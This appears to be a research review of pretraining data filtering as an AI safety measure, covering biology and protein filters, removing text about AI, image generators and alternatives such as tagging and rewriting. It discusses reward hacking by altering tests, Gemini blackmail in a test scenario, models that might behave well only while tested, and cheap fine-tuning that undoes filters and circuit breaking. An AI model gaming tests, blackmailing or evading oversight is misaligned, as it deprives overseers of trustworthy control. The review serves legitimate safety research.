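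These errors were partly deliberate, because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little. It set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter could remove a document even if the classifier rated it as very probably harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, the same two stages would have removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. The team trained and released a model with that milder filter but left it out of the main tests, so it is unclear how much of the removal was necessary.

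### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding it:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with written instructions on what counts as harmful
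- two versions of a method that compares how well two models predict a document, one of which has been exposed to harmful text
- a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of words
- a search for the names of dangerous things, scored by how densely they occur

They rated every method except the name search by its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

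Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94. Sonnet cost too much to run over a whole corpus, so the team used the small model, either alone or combined with another method.

Chen and colleagues then pretrained models on the filtered text, and the ranking of the filters changed. Adding the name search to the small model brought no consistent improvement. When Sonnet checked the documents that the small model had flagged, the resulting language model did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the F1 scores were misleading because they came from documents that other language models had written in answer to test questions, and real web pages are more varied. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, had poor precision but a clear effect on the trained model, so a classifier's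 score is a weak guide to how a filter will affect the model.

The team chose the small model alone and tried it at several thresholds. For multiple-choice tests, they measured how much ability survived by comparing each model's accuracy with guessing:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{accuracy with filter} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy without filter} - 25\%}.$$

In the comparison of filters, aggressive filtering put ordinary chemistry and biology ability most at risk. The chosen filter caused no clear harm to natural science, prose, code or general knowledge at the thresholds tested. Mathematics improved at some thresholds and got worse at others, which looks like noise.

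At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the harmful questions, which also came from WMDP, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and no harmless ability dropped significantly. Random guessing would get 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. The absolute drop is 2.9 percentage points, and the unfiltered model didn't score far above chance to begin with. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could easily be anywhere from 22% to 44%. Anthropic also picked this threshold after seeing the results for all of them, which tends to make the chosen threshold look better than it is.

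By the same formula, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* reduced knowledge by 42–46% on the full WMDP-Bio question set. The two results are similar, although the models, corpora and questions differ. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its model or how much text it removed, so outsiders can't compare the downsides of the two filters.

### Viral proteins

Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), can help researchers design drugs and vaccines, but they might also help someone design a pathogen. The developers of two open models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of their training sets. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well such filtering works by training models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 49.5 million sequences, with and without four filters.

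| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

A public database records which organism each protein comes from, so these filters needed no classifier to guess a document's subject. They avoid most of the mistakes a text filter makes, so this is a cleaner test of the effect of removing data.

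Filtering lowered performance mainly on viral proteins. One test compared each model's predictions of how mutations change a protein with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the largest model, removing all viruses lowered the average correlation by 0.124 over 31 experiments on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged over 186 experiments on other proteins. The filtered models were also worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins and at predicting which parts of a folded viral protein touch each other. On non-viral proteins, performance at filling in amino acids barely changed, and contact prediction improved slightly in the largest models.

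Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the model trained without viruses. The filtered model still improved about a third as much because some of what it learned from other proteins carries over to viral ones. Both models improved equally on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the growing gap matches what Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

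The drop varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for six of the 31 mutation experiments but a little over half of the total drop. They were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on this test. For the influenza family, the correlation fell by just 0.018. The drop was probably larger for retroviruses because the unfiltered models predicted them best and so had the most ability to lose. A small drop doesn't show that the filter failed, since the model may have had little ability to remove, but it isn't evidence of protection either.

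Removing more data had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but harmed the prediction of hidden viral amino acids only 1.6 times as much. The model remained about as good as before at the virus families a filter left in. This helps a developer who wants to block a few dangerous viruses and keep the rest, but it also means a filter gives little protection against any family it doesn't list.

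### How long the effect lasts

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to survive further training by users, and post-training safeguards usually don't. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before any further training, the two methods worked about equally well. But circuit breaking soon stopped working when the researchers trained the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents could remove this safeguard by accident. The filtered models' scores didn't change, because the new text contained nothing about the missing subject.

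Deliberate training on the missing subject is a harder test. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training defences had withstood. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Casper made the stronger claim that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

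The protein study found nearly the opposite. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 worth of computing time. The restored model was slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but in later tests it behaved much like a model trained on unfiltered data. Even legitimate training on laboratory data from non-viral proteins restored part of the missing ability. The AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on both studies, calls filtering of protein models "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

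The two studies disagree more about what counts as durable than about the facts. *Deep Ignorance* compares filtering with other safeguards, and filtering did very well by that standard. Maiwald and colleagues ask how much it would cost to undo the filtering. From the running times published in *Deep Ignorance*, they estimate that reversing that filter would also take less than $100 of computing power. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because someone able to run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

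The amounts of training support the same conclusion. The published figures imply that the largest protein model needed roughly 0.3–0.4 billion tokens to regain its ability to predict mutations, and 0.8–1.3 billion to predict hidden viral amino acids as well as before. The whole test in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.3 billion. An amino acid carries less information than a word, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but they are no reason to think the protein filter was weaker. The protein researchers simply kept training until the model had recovered.

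Suitable data is harder to gather for restoring a language model's knowledge than for training a model on viral sequences. Most viral sequences are in public databases with labels attached, and Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their estimate. For a language model, someone would have to collect and select the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. But that sum also paid for writing the questions, and the papers in the biology set were already published. Nobody has measured how well a cheap, careless collection would work, so it is uncertain how much protection this obstacle gives.

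Filtering may also be harder to undo in larger models. The cost of recovery rose with each increase in the size of the protein models, from a few cents to $80, because larger models lost more to filtering. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But their largest model has 3 billion parameters, and these results aren't enough to predict the cost for a model hundreds of times that size.

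Other evidence suggests that filtering leaves some of the ability in place. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that excluded knowledge sometimes came back quickly, and that simple probes could detect dangerous signals in what the models had learned from the permitted data. All of this concerns knowledge rather than a model's tendencies, which don't depend on precise facts.

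### Information that the user supplies

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the target subjects, then tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking addressed this weakness by disrupting the model's handling of the subject even when the prompt contained the answer, and a model with both safeguards resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either alone. No combination held up when the models were given the abstracts and had also received further training on the subject.

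The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the test shows only that filtered models can find an answer in a short text. A model would help a malicious user most by following a long technical paper, noticing an error in it or filling in a missing step. The test didn't measure those abilities, and filtering might weaken them even when the user supplies the source.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the danger is also limited because a person could find the same information with a search tool and no model. This is true of a single fact, but a capable model can also read hundreds of papers, combine them and explain them to a beginner. A person with a search engine would need training and time to do the same. Filtering therefore provides less protection when models routinely search the web than the tests without documents suggest, at least for publicly available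 information.

A filtered model can still use sensitive documents it is given. Developers who keep their weights private could therefore filter the training data for a model everyone uses, and connect that model to a database of sensitive papers only for users they trust, such as a vaccine laboratory. Developers of open-weight models can't restrict access this way because they can't control which documents people give the model.

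### What legitimate researchers lose

Without such access, people who work on a subject for good reasons bear nearly all of the loss from filtering it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the papers that the weak filter removed from the annealing text were mostly about medicine, public health and virology. A doctor who asks about hepatitis B, or a student who asks how antibiotics fail, needs a model trained on that kind of text.

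None of the three studies measured this loss directly. The tests of harmless ability covered school biology, general science and non-viral proteins, and the filters did well on them partly because the researchers had counted the neighbouring subjects as part of the target. In the protein study, "selective" means that filtering spared everything except viruses, not that it spared harmless work on viruses. Predicting how a viral protein mutates helps with vaccine design as well as misuse, and the largest losses were for retroviruses, a major subject of medical research.

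A more precise filter would reduce this loss, and so would removing single passages instead of whole documents. But some facts are useful both to researchers and to people who want to do harm, and no classifier can separate the two uses. To decide whether to remove such facts, a developer would need to know how much the model's help matters to each group, which none of these tests measures. Maiwald and colleagues state that no benchmark yet connects their scores to the risk of actual harm, and WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a laboratory procedure.

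## Does filtering change what a model tends to do?

The biology filters were meant to remove knowledge, which is what a model can state or do. Developers also care about propensities, which are what a model tends to do. They might hope that a model will be less abusive, less deceptive or less willing to help criminals if it has read less about such behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering changes what a model tends to do. In *Deep Ignorance*, they suggest that it would protect durably only against unwanted knowledge, because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents can remove the fact. A propensity such as toxicity, or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise information. For example, a model can agree to help with a burglary in the same words it uses to agree to help with homework.

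O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, both of which had some training in following instructions. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions of each model and graded their answers to 250 harmful requests. When the attack was further training on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered ones. When the attack was a prompt full of examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, the filtered versions were much more vulnerable on average. Circuit breaking, the post-training method that had failed so quickly in the biology tests, worked well here.

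This is thin support for a broad hypothesis. It comes from one pair of small models, and the grades reflected both how willing a model was to comply and how correct and specific its answer was, so they mix propensity with knowledge. Filtering also clearly has some effect on propensities, since the strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried on C4 halved toxic output. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about how well that effect survives attempts to undo it.

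### Removing text about AI

Pretraining data also includes a lot of text about AI, such as novels about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model told that it is an AI might then behave like the AIs in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that developers don't intend, such as deception or resisting shutdown.

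Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether filtering changes what a model tends to do by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. For one model, they removed text about AI with a two-stage blocklist. The first stage flagged general discussion of AI, and the second flagged negative descriptions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the data for the main part of training and 7.9% of the data for the final part. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

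Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. The documents were news articles, research papers, lectures and stories about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. One model's documents showed the AI choosing the misaligned action, and the other's showed it choosing the aligned one. A further model was trained on the filtered text plus the documents showing aligned choices.

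The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. The artificial documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, but not those in the 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The textbook questions therefore test whether an effect spreads to situations that the artificial documents didn't describe.

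The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the last two columns, the models had been through the same post-training, and the prompt described them as AI assistants.

| Training text | Articles, before post-training | Textbook, before | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
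| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4.2 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Much of the difference remained after post-training, though its size depended on the prompt. On the article questions, the difference was 10 points with the prompt used in the table, 6 points when the prompt described the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless", and 4 points when the prompt didn't describe the model.

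A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% doesn't show a strong inclination to misbehave. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever answer was listed first, which may explain some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%.

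A rough calculation suggests that the habit isn't the whole explanation. With most prompts, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. A model would reach 60% if it chose by position alone in a fifth of cases and showed no preference for either position in the rest. If it made the misaligned choice in 31% of those other cases, as the filtered model did overall, its score would be

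$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 31\% \approx 35\%,$$

which is still well below 44.7%.

### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Adding good examples lowered the misalignment rate on the article questions by 36 points, more than twice as much as filtering did. Combining the two lowered it by another 5 points before post-training. After post-training, the filter made no consistent difference to models trained on good examples. It lowered their rate by about 2 points when the prompt described them as AI assistants, and raised it by about 2 points when the prompt didn't describe them.

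Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to add good examples than to try to remove every bad one. But the blocklist removed most text about AI, whether the AI in it behaved well or badly, so the experiment didn't quite compare those two approaches. A filter that removed only the bad examples might have a larger or smaller effect.

The added documents also had an advantage, because the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 good examples for each article question. The low rate on the textbook questions shows that the model did more than memorise answers. But the same question-writing model wrote both sets of questions, which had the same format and dealt with similar dangers.

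Tice and colleagues also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include kind and dependable AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has an AI companion. These reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents based on test questions did, so a developer who adds positive fiction about AI shouldn't expect the misalignment rate to fall to 9%. They suggest the main reason may be that the documents were more similar to the test, though stories also spend many words on plot and scenery.

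Filtering lowered general ability less than training on good examples did. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven ordinary tests, compared with 48% for the filtered model and 45% for the model given good examples throughout training. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be chance.

### When a model sees the bad examples

Bad examples spread throughout training raised the misalignment rate by only 6 points on the article questions and by less than 1 point on the textbook ones. A smaller amount added late in training had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them bad examples, its misalignment rate on the article questions rose from 44.7% to 73.5%.

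Post-training then reversed the order of some of these models. The misalignment rate of the model that had seen bad examples throughout training fell to 26.8%, well below the unfiltered model's 41.0%, while the model that had seen them only at the end was at 47.5%. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, which is also how Li and colleagues explained their results with 4chan text. But the early-exposure model's rate had already dropped sharply near the start of the final part of pretraining, while it was still seeing bad examples, and the researchers have no clear explanation for that. This evidence is too weak to justify adding bad examples to training data.

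In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the finished models further on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. Misalignment rates in the unfiltered model and the one with bad examples rose back to about where they had been before post-training. The filtered model and the one with good examples didn't get worse.

Filtering thus changed a propensity, and the change survived ordinary further training, which is more than the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* suggests. The two may be compatible. A model's predictions about how an AI will behave come largely from documents that mention AI, and a blocklist can find most of those, much as it can find papers on virology. Rudeness and compliance appear in text on every subject. A propensity may therefore be easier to filter out when the text that teaches it is about a specific subject. But nobody deliberately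 trained the filtered model to misbehave in this test, so the test provides little evidence about whether filtering would withstand an attack.

The test also measures only which of two written actions a model picks, and models of this size can't carry out a long deception. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their post-training was simpler than what leading developers use. They also found that good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, starts misbehaving in unrelated ways.

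### Can a model recognise misconduct it has never read about?

When the team announced its first results online, one reader objected that filtering out text about reward hacking might help directly but do harm indirectly. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in training by unintended means, such as altering the tests that check its code. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often, but training environments have flaws, so the model will probably discover it eventually and be rewarded for it.

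The reader argued that what happens next depends on what the model has read. The filter removes most of what people have written about which AI actions are good or bad. Without that text, a model is less likely to correct itself and more likely to draw the wrong lesson from being rewarded. By this argument, a test like the one in *Alignment Pretraining* could make filtering look better than it is, because it measures how often a model chooses the bad action, not what happens when training rewards that action.

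The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. Their own main worry was that filtered models would understand AI much less well, and so be worse at alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public about the risks. They preferred adding good examples, and suggested writing some in which an AI learns to exploit a badly designed reward but otherwise stays good. The reader was much more supportive of this approach.

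The paper makes the related point that many of its good examples describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model has seen almost no AI facing such a decision. This fits the finding that a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise it. But neither the objection nor the reply has been tested directly. That would require training filtered and unfiltered models in an environment that rewards cheating and checking how far the misconduct spreads.

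Another reader raised a more basic objection, that the greatest danger doesn't come from imitation. More power would help an AI achieve almost any goal, and a capable AI could work this out without having read about it. Filtering or good examples might then remove the early warning signs and leave the danger in place. Tests on models too weak to seize power can't show whether this objection is right.

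### Leaving out details of how models are tested

Some proposals would filter text about AI to limit what a model knows about its own supervision. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes removing documents about a model's internal workings or the methods people use to detect and stop misaligned AI. The crudest version of this filter would drop whole forums about alignment and the main archive of machine-learning papers. The paper predicts large gains in safety with almost no loss of general ability, but the model would be much less useful to a developer who wants help with AI research.

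In a narrower proposal, *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (Cam Tice, November 2026) suggests that developers of potentially dangerous models filter out information about specific training environments, evaluations and methods of oversight. Tice is concerned that models have begun to reason about how their training works and how their answers might affect it. A model that knows the details of a test could behave well only while taking it. Removing those details would make such reasoning less useful and might preserve people's ability to catch misbehaviour.

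This kind of filtering targets specific facts, where the evidence for filtering is strongest. It also keeps the general discussion of right and wrong, which should stay in according to the objection about reward hacking. But the case for it rests mainly on conceptual arguments so far, and Tice wants more experiments before making a formal recommendation. A capable model might also infer from the situation that it is being tested, even if it has never read about that test.

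### Unsafe images from safe training images

The best-controlled evidence that a model can produce what it was never shown comes from image generation. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, such as violence, nudity and self-harm. Each trained model then produced 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to draw out unsafe content. The LlavaGuard classifier labelled both the training images and the generated ones. The table shows the percentage of generated images labelled unsafe for the models trained on about eight million pictures.

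| Unsafe share of training images | All prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2%, as collected | 20.6 | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 0.5 | 29.2 |

Filtering helped without measurably reducing image quality, but removing every flagged picture from the original collection lowered the rate for adversarial prompts by only about a fifth. The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 26.2% over all prompts in a collection of one million, and 20.6% in a collection of eight million.

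Stricter filtering lowered the remaining 16.6% only to 13.6%. In case LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images, Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that four separate classifiers all considered safe, which discarded another 14.7% of the collection. Their main collection consisted of pictures made by other image generators, so they also tried training on 1.5 million real web images that had passed LlavaGuard's filter. This raised the rate to 23.1%.

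The filter didn't cover the data used to train the image generator's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. The encoder had already been trained on other data, so the whole system hadn't been kept away from unsafe material. Replacing it with an encoder designed to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%. The rate didn't fall when the researchers instead kept the original encoder and removed the direction in its output that they had linked to unsafe content.

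Friedrich and colleagues infer, mainly by ruling out alternatives, that the generator itself combines safe parts into unsafe pictures. For example, a model trained on pictures of kitchen knives, frightened faces and red paint has most of the parts needed to draw a stabbing. A more direct test would also remove some of the safe parts from the training data and check whether the unsafe combinations disappear.

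Differences between types of content support the inference. The rates for nudity and sexual content rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training images, while the rates for hate and self-harm had no significant relationship with that share. A model has to learn from pictures what a naked body looks like, but it can depict humiliation by arranging ordinary people in a cruel scene. *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar distinction, in that filtering had the most effect where the model needed specific information.

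However, these results are more about ability than spontaneous tendency. Filtering failed to remove the models' ability to draw what the prompt described, but they rarely produced unsafe images unless the prompt sought them. Nobody had trained them to refuse. The equivalent for a language model would be writing the racist essay in Jeff Wu's argument against filtering.

Later training also undid some of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues trained each model further on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labelled safe. The rate for the model with no unsafe training images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, a larger increase than for the other models trained on about eight million pictures. It was still the safest of them, but its lead over the model with 9.6% unsafe training images fell from 9.8 points to 6.9. The further training may have made the models better at drawing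 in general, including drawing unsafe things.

### Traits that survive the removal of their examples

Language models can pick up a behaviour from data that doesn't seem to contain it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) studies this in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. Developers can try to remove an unwanted behaviour by filtering out the examples that show it, but the researchers report that this often works surprisingly poorly.

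The researchers looked at three things that Google's Gemini models sometimes do: express distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, doubt that the year is 2026, and resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. To trace these habits, they trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash that hadn't been through post-training on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's post-training data. In one version of the training set, a more advanced Gemini model had written the answers. In others, the answers came from OLMo's own data or from other companies' models.

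The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared when Gemini had written the answers, but not when the other models had. These two habits therefore came mostly from the answers. The distress depended more on which prompts the training used than on which model answered them.

The researchers then changed only the examples that seemed most relevant. For the date habit, these were the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 for which an answer involved role-play, since Gemini seems to treat the blackmail scenario as a role to play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the habit, even though Gemini had written all the other answers. Deleting these prompts and their answers instead had almost no effect.

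This helps to explain why filtering can fail even when it finds the right examples. Deleting the answers that mention dates leaves the model with no instruction about dates, so it has to generalise from the remaining answers, which still come from a model with the habit. OLMo's answers show it a different way to respond. Good examples also had a larger effect than filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps for a similar reason. When a filter removes examples, the model's behaviour in those cases depends on what else it has learned.

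It isn't clear what in the remaining answers carries the habit. Some may contain versions of it too mild for a filter to detect. The model may also infer from the answers as a whole what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, and adopt that assistant's other habits. A third possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text because another model with that trait wrote it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a model could pick up a preference for a particular animal from faithful paraphrases of text on unrelated subjects, and even from text that contradicted the preference. A filter that examines content couldn't detect a trait passed on this way.

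Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain Gemini's habits, though. The evidence for it comes mostly from cases where the teacher and student started from the same initial weights, and the two Gemini models didn't. The student also doubted the date less often than the teacher did, but blackmailed more often.

Reading the data carefully may not be enough to predict such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who examined a sample of them identified the behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team had searched for surprising cases, so these figures don't show how often normal data has such effects.

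Google DeepMind calls its results preliminary, and they concern thousands of example answers, not the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus. Most pretraining text also comes from many people, whose writing doesn't share one set of habits the way a single model's answers do. The results may apply more directly to pretraining as corpora include more text written by models. A filter could then remove every document in which a model behaves badly and still leave millions of others by the same model.

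## What can developers do with suspect text besides discarding it?

A filter either keeps a document or removes it. Developers can also show the model suspect text less often, mark it, rewrite it, hide some of its words, or confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that they can later delete. The right choice depends mostly on whether the finished model should know what the text contains.

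### Sampling doubtful text less often

Glaisher wanted to keep every reading and give the doubtful ones less weight. The nearest equivalent for a corpus is to sample doubtful text less often. Suppose a developer sorts the corpus into groups, and group $b$ contains $n_b$ tokens. If training uses $T$ tokens in all and takes a share $w_b$ of them from this group, the model sees each of the group's documents on average

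$$r_b = \frac{w_b\,T}{n_b}$$

times. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, a group of 100 billion tokens with a 2% share appears twice over. A group of one trillion tokens with a 1% share appears 0.1 times, so the model sees about a tenth of it. A filter sets the share to zero.

Marin, an open project that trains language models, chooses these shares by experiment. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the project began with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. Its programs removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and 13.7 billion tokens from documents that contained test answers. They then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. Code, prose and mathematics each had their own quality thresholds, so a page of equations shouldn't get a low score just for being unlike prose.

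The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these 200 groups and tested them. It then fitted a regression that predicts test performance from each group's share of the mixture, and used it to choose the mixture for the large run. A low-quality group can therefore stay in the corpus if it improves predicted performance. More than 90% of the original tokens remained available for sampling, although many of the datasets had already been filtered by their makers.

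This method rates text only by its effect on the chosen tests. If none of those tests involves a particular dialect, the regression gives text no credit for representing it. Results from small models may also be a poor guide to which data suits a large one, as Reflection found with its quality tiers.

Other experiments support weighting for ordinary differences in quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, compared one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each. Repeating better documents more often consistently beat keeping everything above a single cutoff. Some of the benefit of quality filters comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. *Organize the Web* (2025) measured the mix that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects and found that sampling in those proportions preserved up to 84% of the filter's benefit. The same approach worked considerably worse for DCLM's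 filter, so that filter must depend more on differences between documents of the same kind.

Giving harmful text less weight in training has worked poorly. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, multiplied each sentence's influence on training by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is a score that falls as the sentence gets more toxic and $\beta$ sets how much the score matters. This reduced toxic output only slightly and significantly harmed the model's general ability. A model trained this way still learns to write some toxic text, because weighting reduces the influence of toxic sentences without removing them.

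### Marking harmful text with a tag

A language model can learn a text and also learn when to produce it, so developers can label suspect text instead of discarding it. Korbak and colleagues did this with a method called conditional training. A classifier scored every sentence in the corpus, and a program put a "good" marker before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trained on all the sentences with their markers. When someone uses the model, the prompt begins with the "good" marker so that the model produces text like the sentences that passed.

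Bayes' rule shows how this relates to filtering. For a piece of text $x$, a perfectly trained model would give

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x)}{P(\text{good})}.$$

With a fixed threshold, $P(\text{good} \mid x)$ is 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails, so conditioning on "good" gives the distribution a model would learn from a corpus without the failing text. A model trained on tagged data should therefore write like one trained on filtered data, while its internal representations also benefit from the text that a filter would have removed.

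The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. Tags reduced the average toxicity of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1, and slightly improved the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage. The researchers also tried to discourage models from revealing personal data and from writing Python code that breaks a style guide. Filtering did well in all three tasks, and it beat tags on code style. But in the tasks on personal data and code, filtering moved the model's output further than any other method did from the output of a much stronger model. Some of the tags' advantage may come from precision, since they applied to single sentences or lines while the filter removed whole documents.

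Tags worked better when they were used throughout training. In the personal data task, the tagged model's final score was 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that received feedback only in the second half of training. Neither tags nor filtering gave complete protection. When another language model searched for prompts that produced bad output, the scores of all the models were still rising after ten rounds.

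A developer can also use tags that need no judgement about harm. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text. Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address then reduced the toxicity of the output more than it did in a model trained without the addresses. However, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites experiments on artificial data in which tags helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text should follow.

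The main drawback of tagging is that the model still learns the harmful text. Anyone who controls the prompt can leave out the "good" marker or use the "bad" one, so tags are unsuitable for keeping weapons knowledge out of an open-weight model. They make more sense for abusive text, which the model may need to recognise.

### Rewriting harmful text

Maini and colleagues kept the subjects of harmful pages but changed how the pages treated them. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, rewrite the harmful pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. This produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst pages, scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those conversations into articles, which they call moral education.

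They also tagged harmful text by inserting a marker at random places, so that it made up 5% of the text's length. While the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

To measure how much each part contributed, the team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them ordinary safety training, and then trained them further on school mathematics. The mathematics is harmless, but training on it often weakens a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this last step.

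| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Strict filtering left the model slightly worse than no filtering, and every addition helped. The filter removed anything with even a mild score, so the result doesn't show that the milder filters developers normally use would make a model worse. The team added the parts in a fixed order, so the 5.1-point gain from moral education might have been larger or smaller if it had come first. The result in the last row depends partly on SafeBeam, which a user who downloads the model can switch off.

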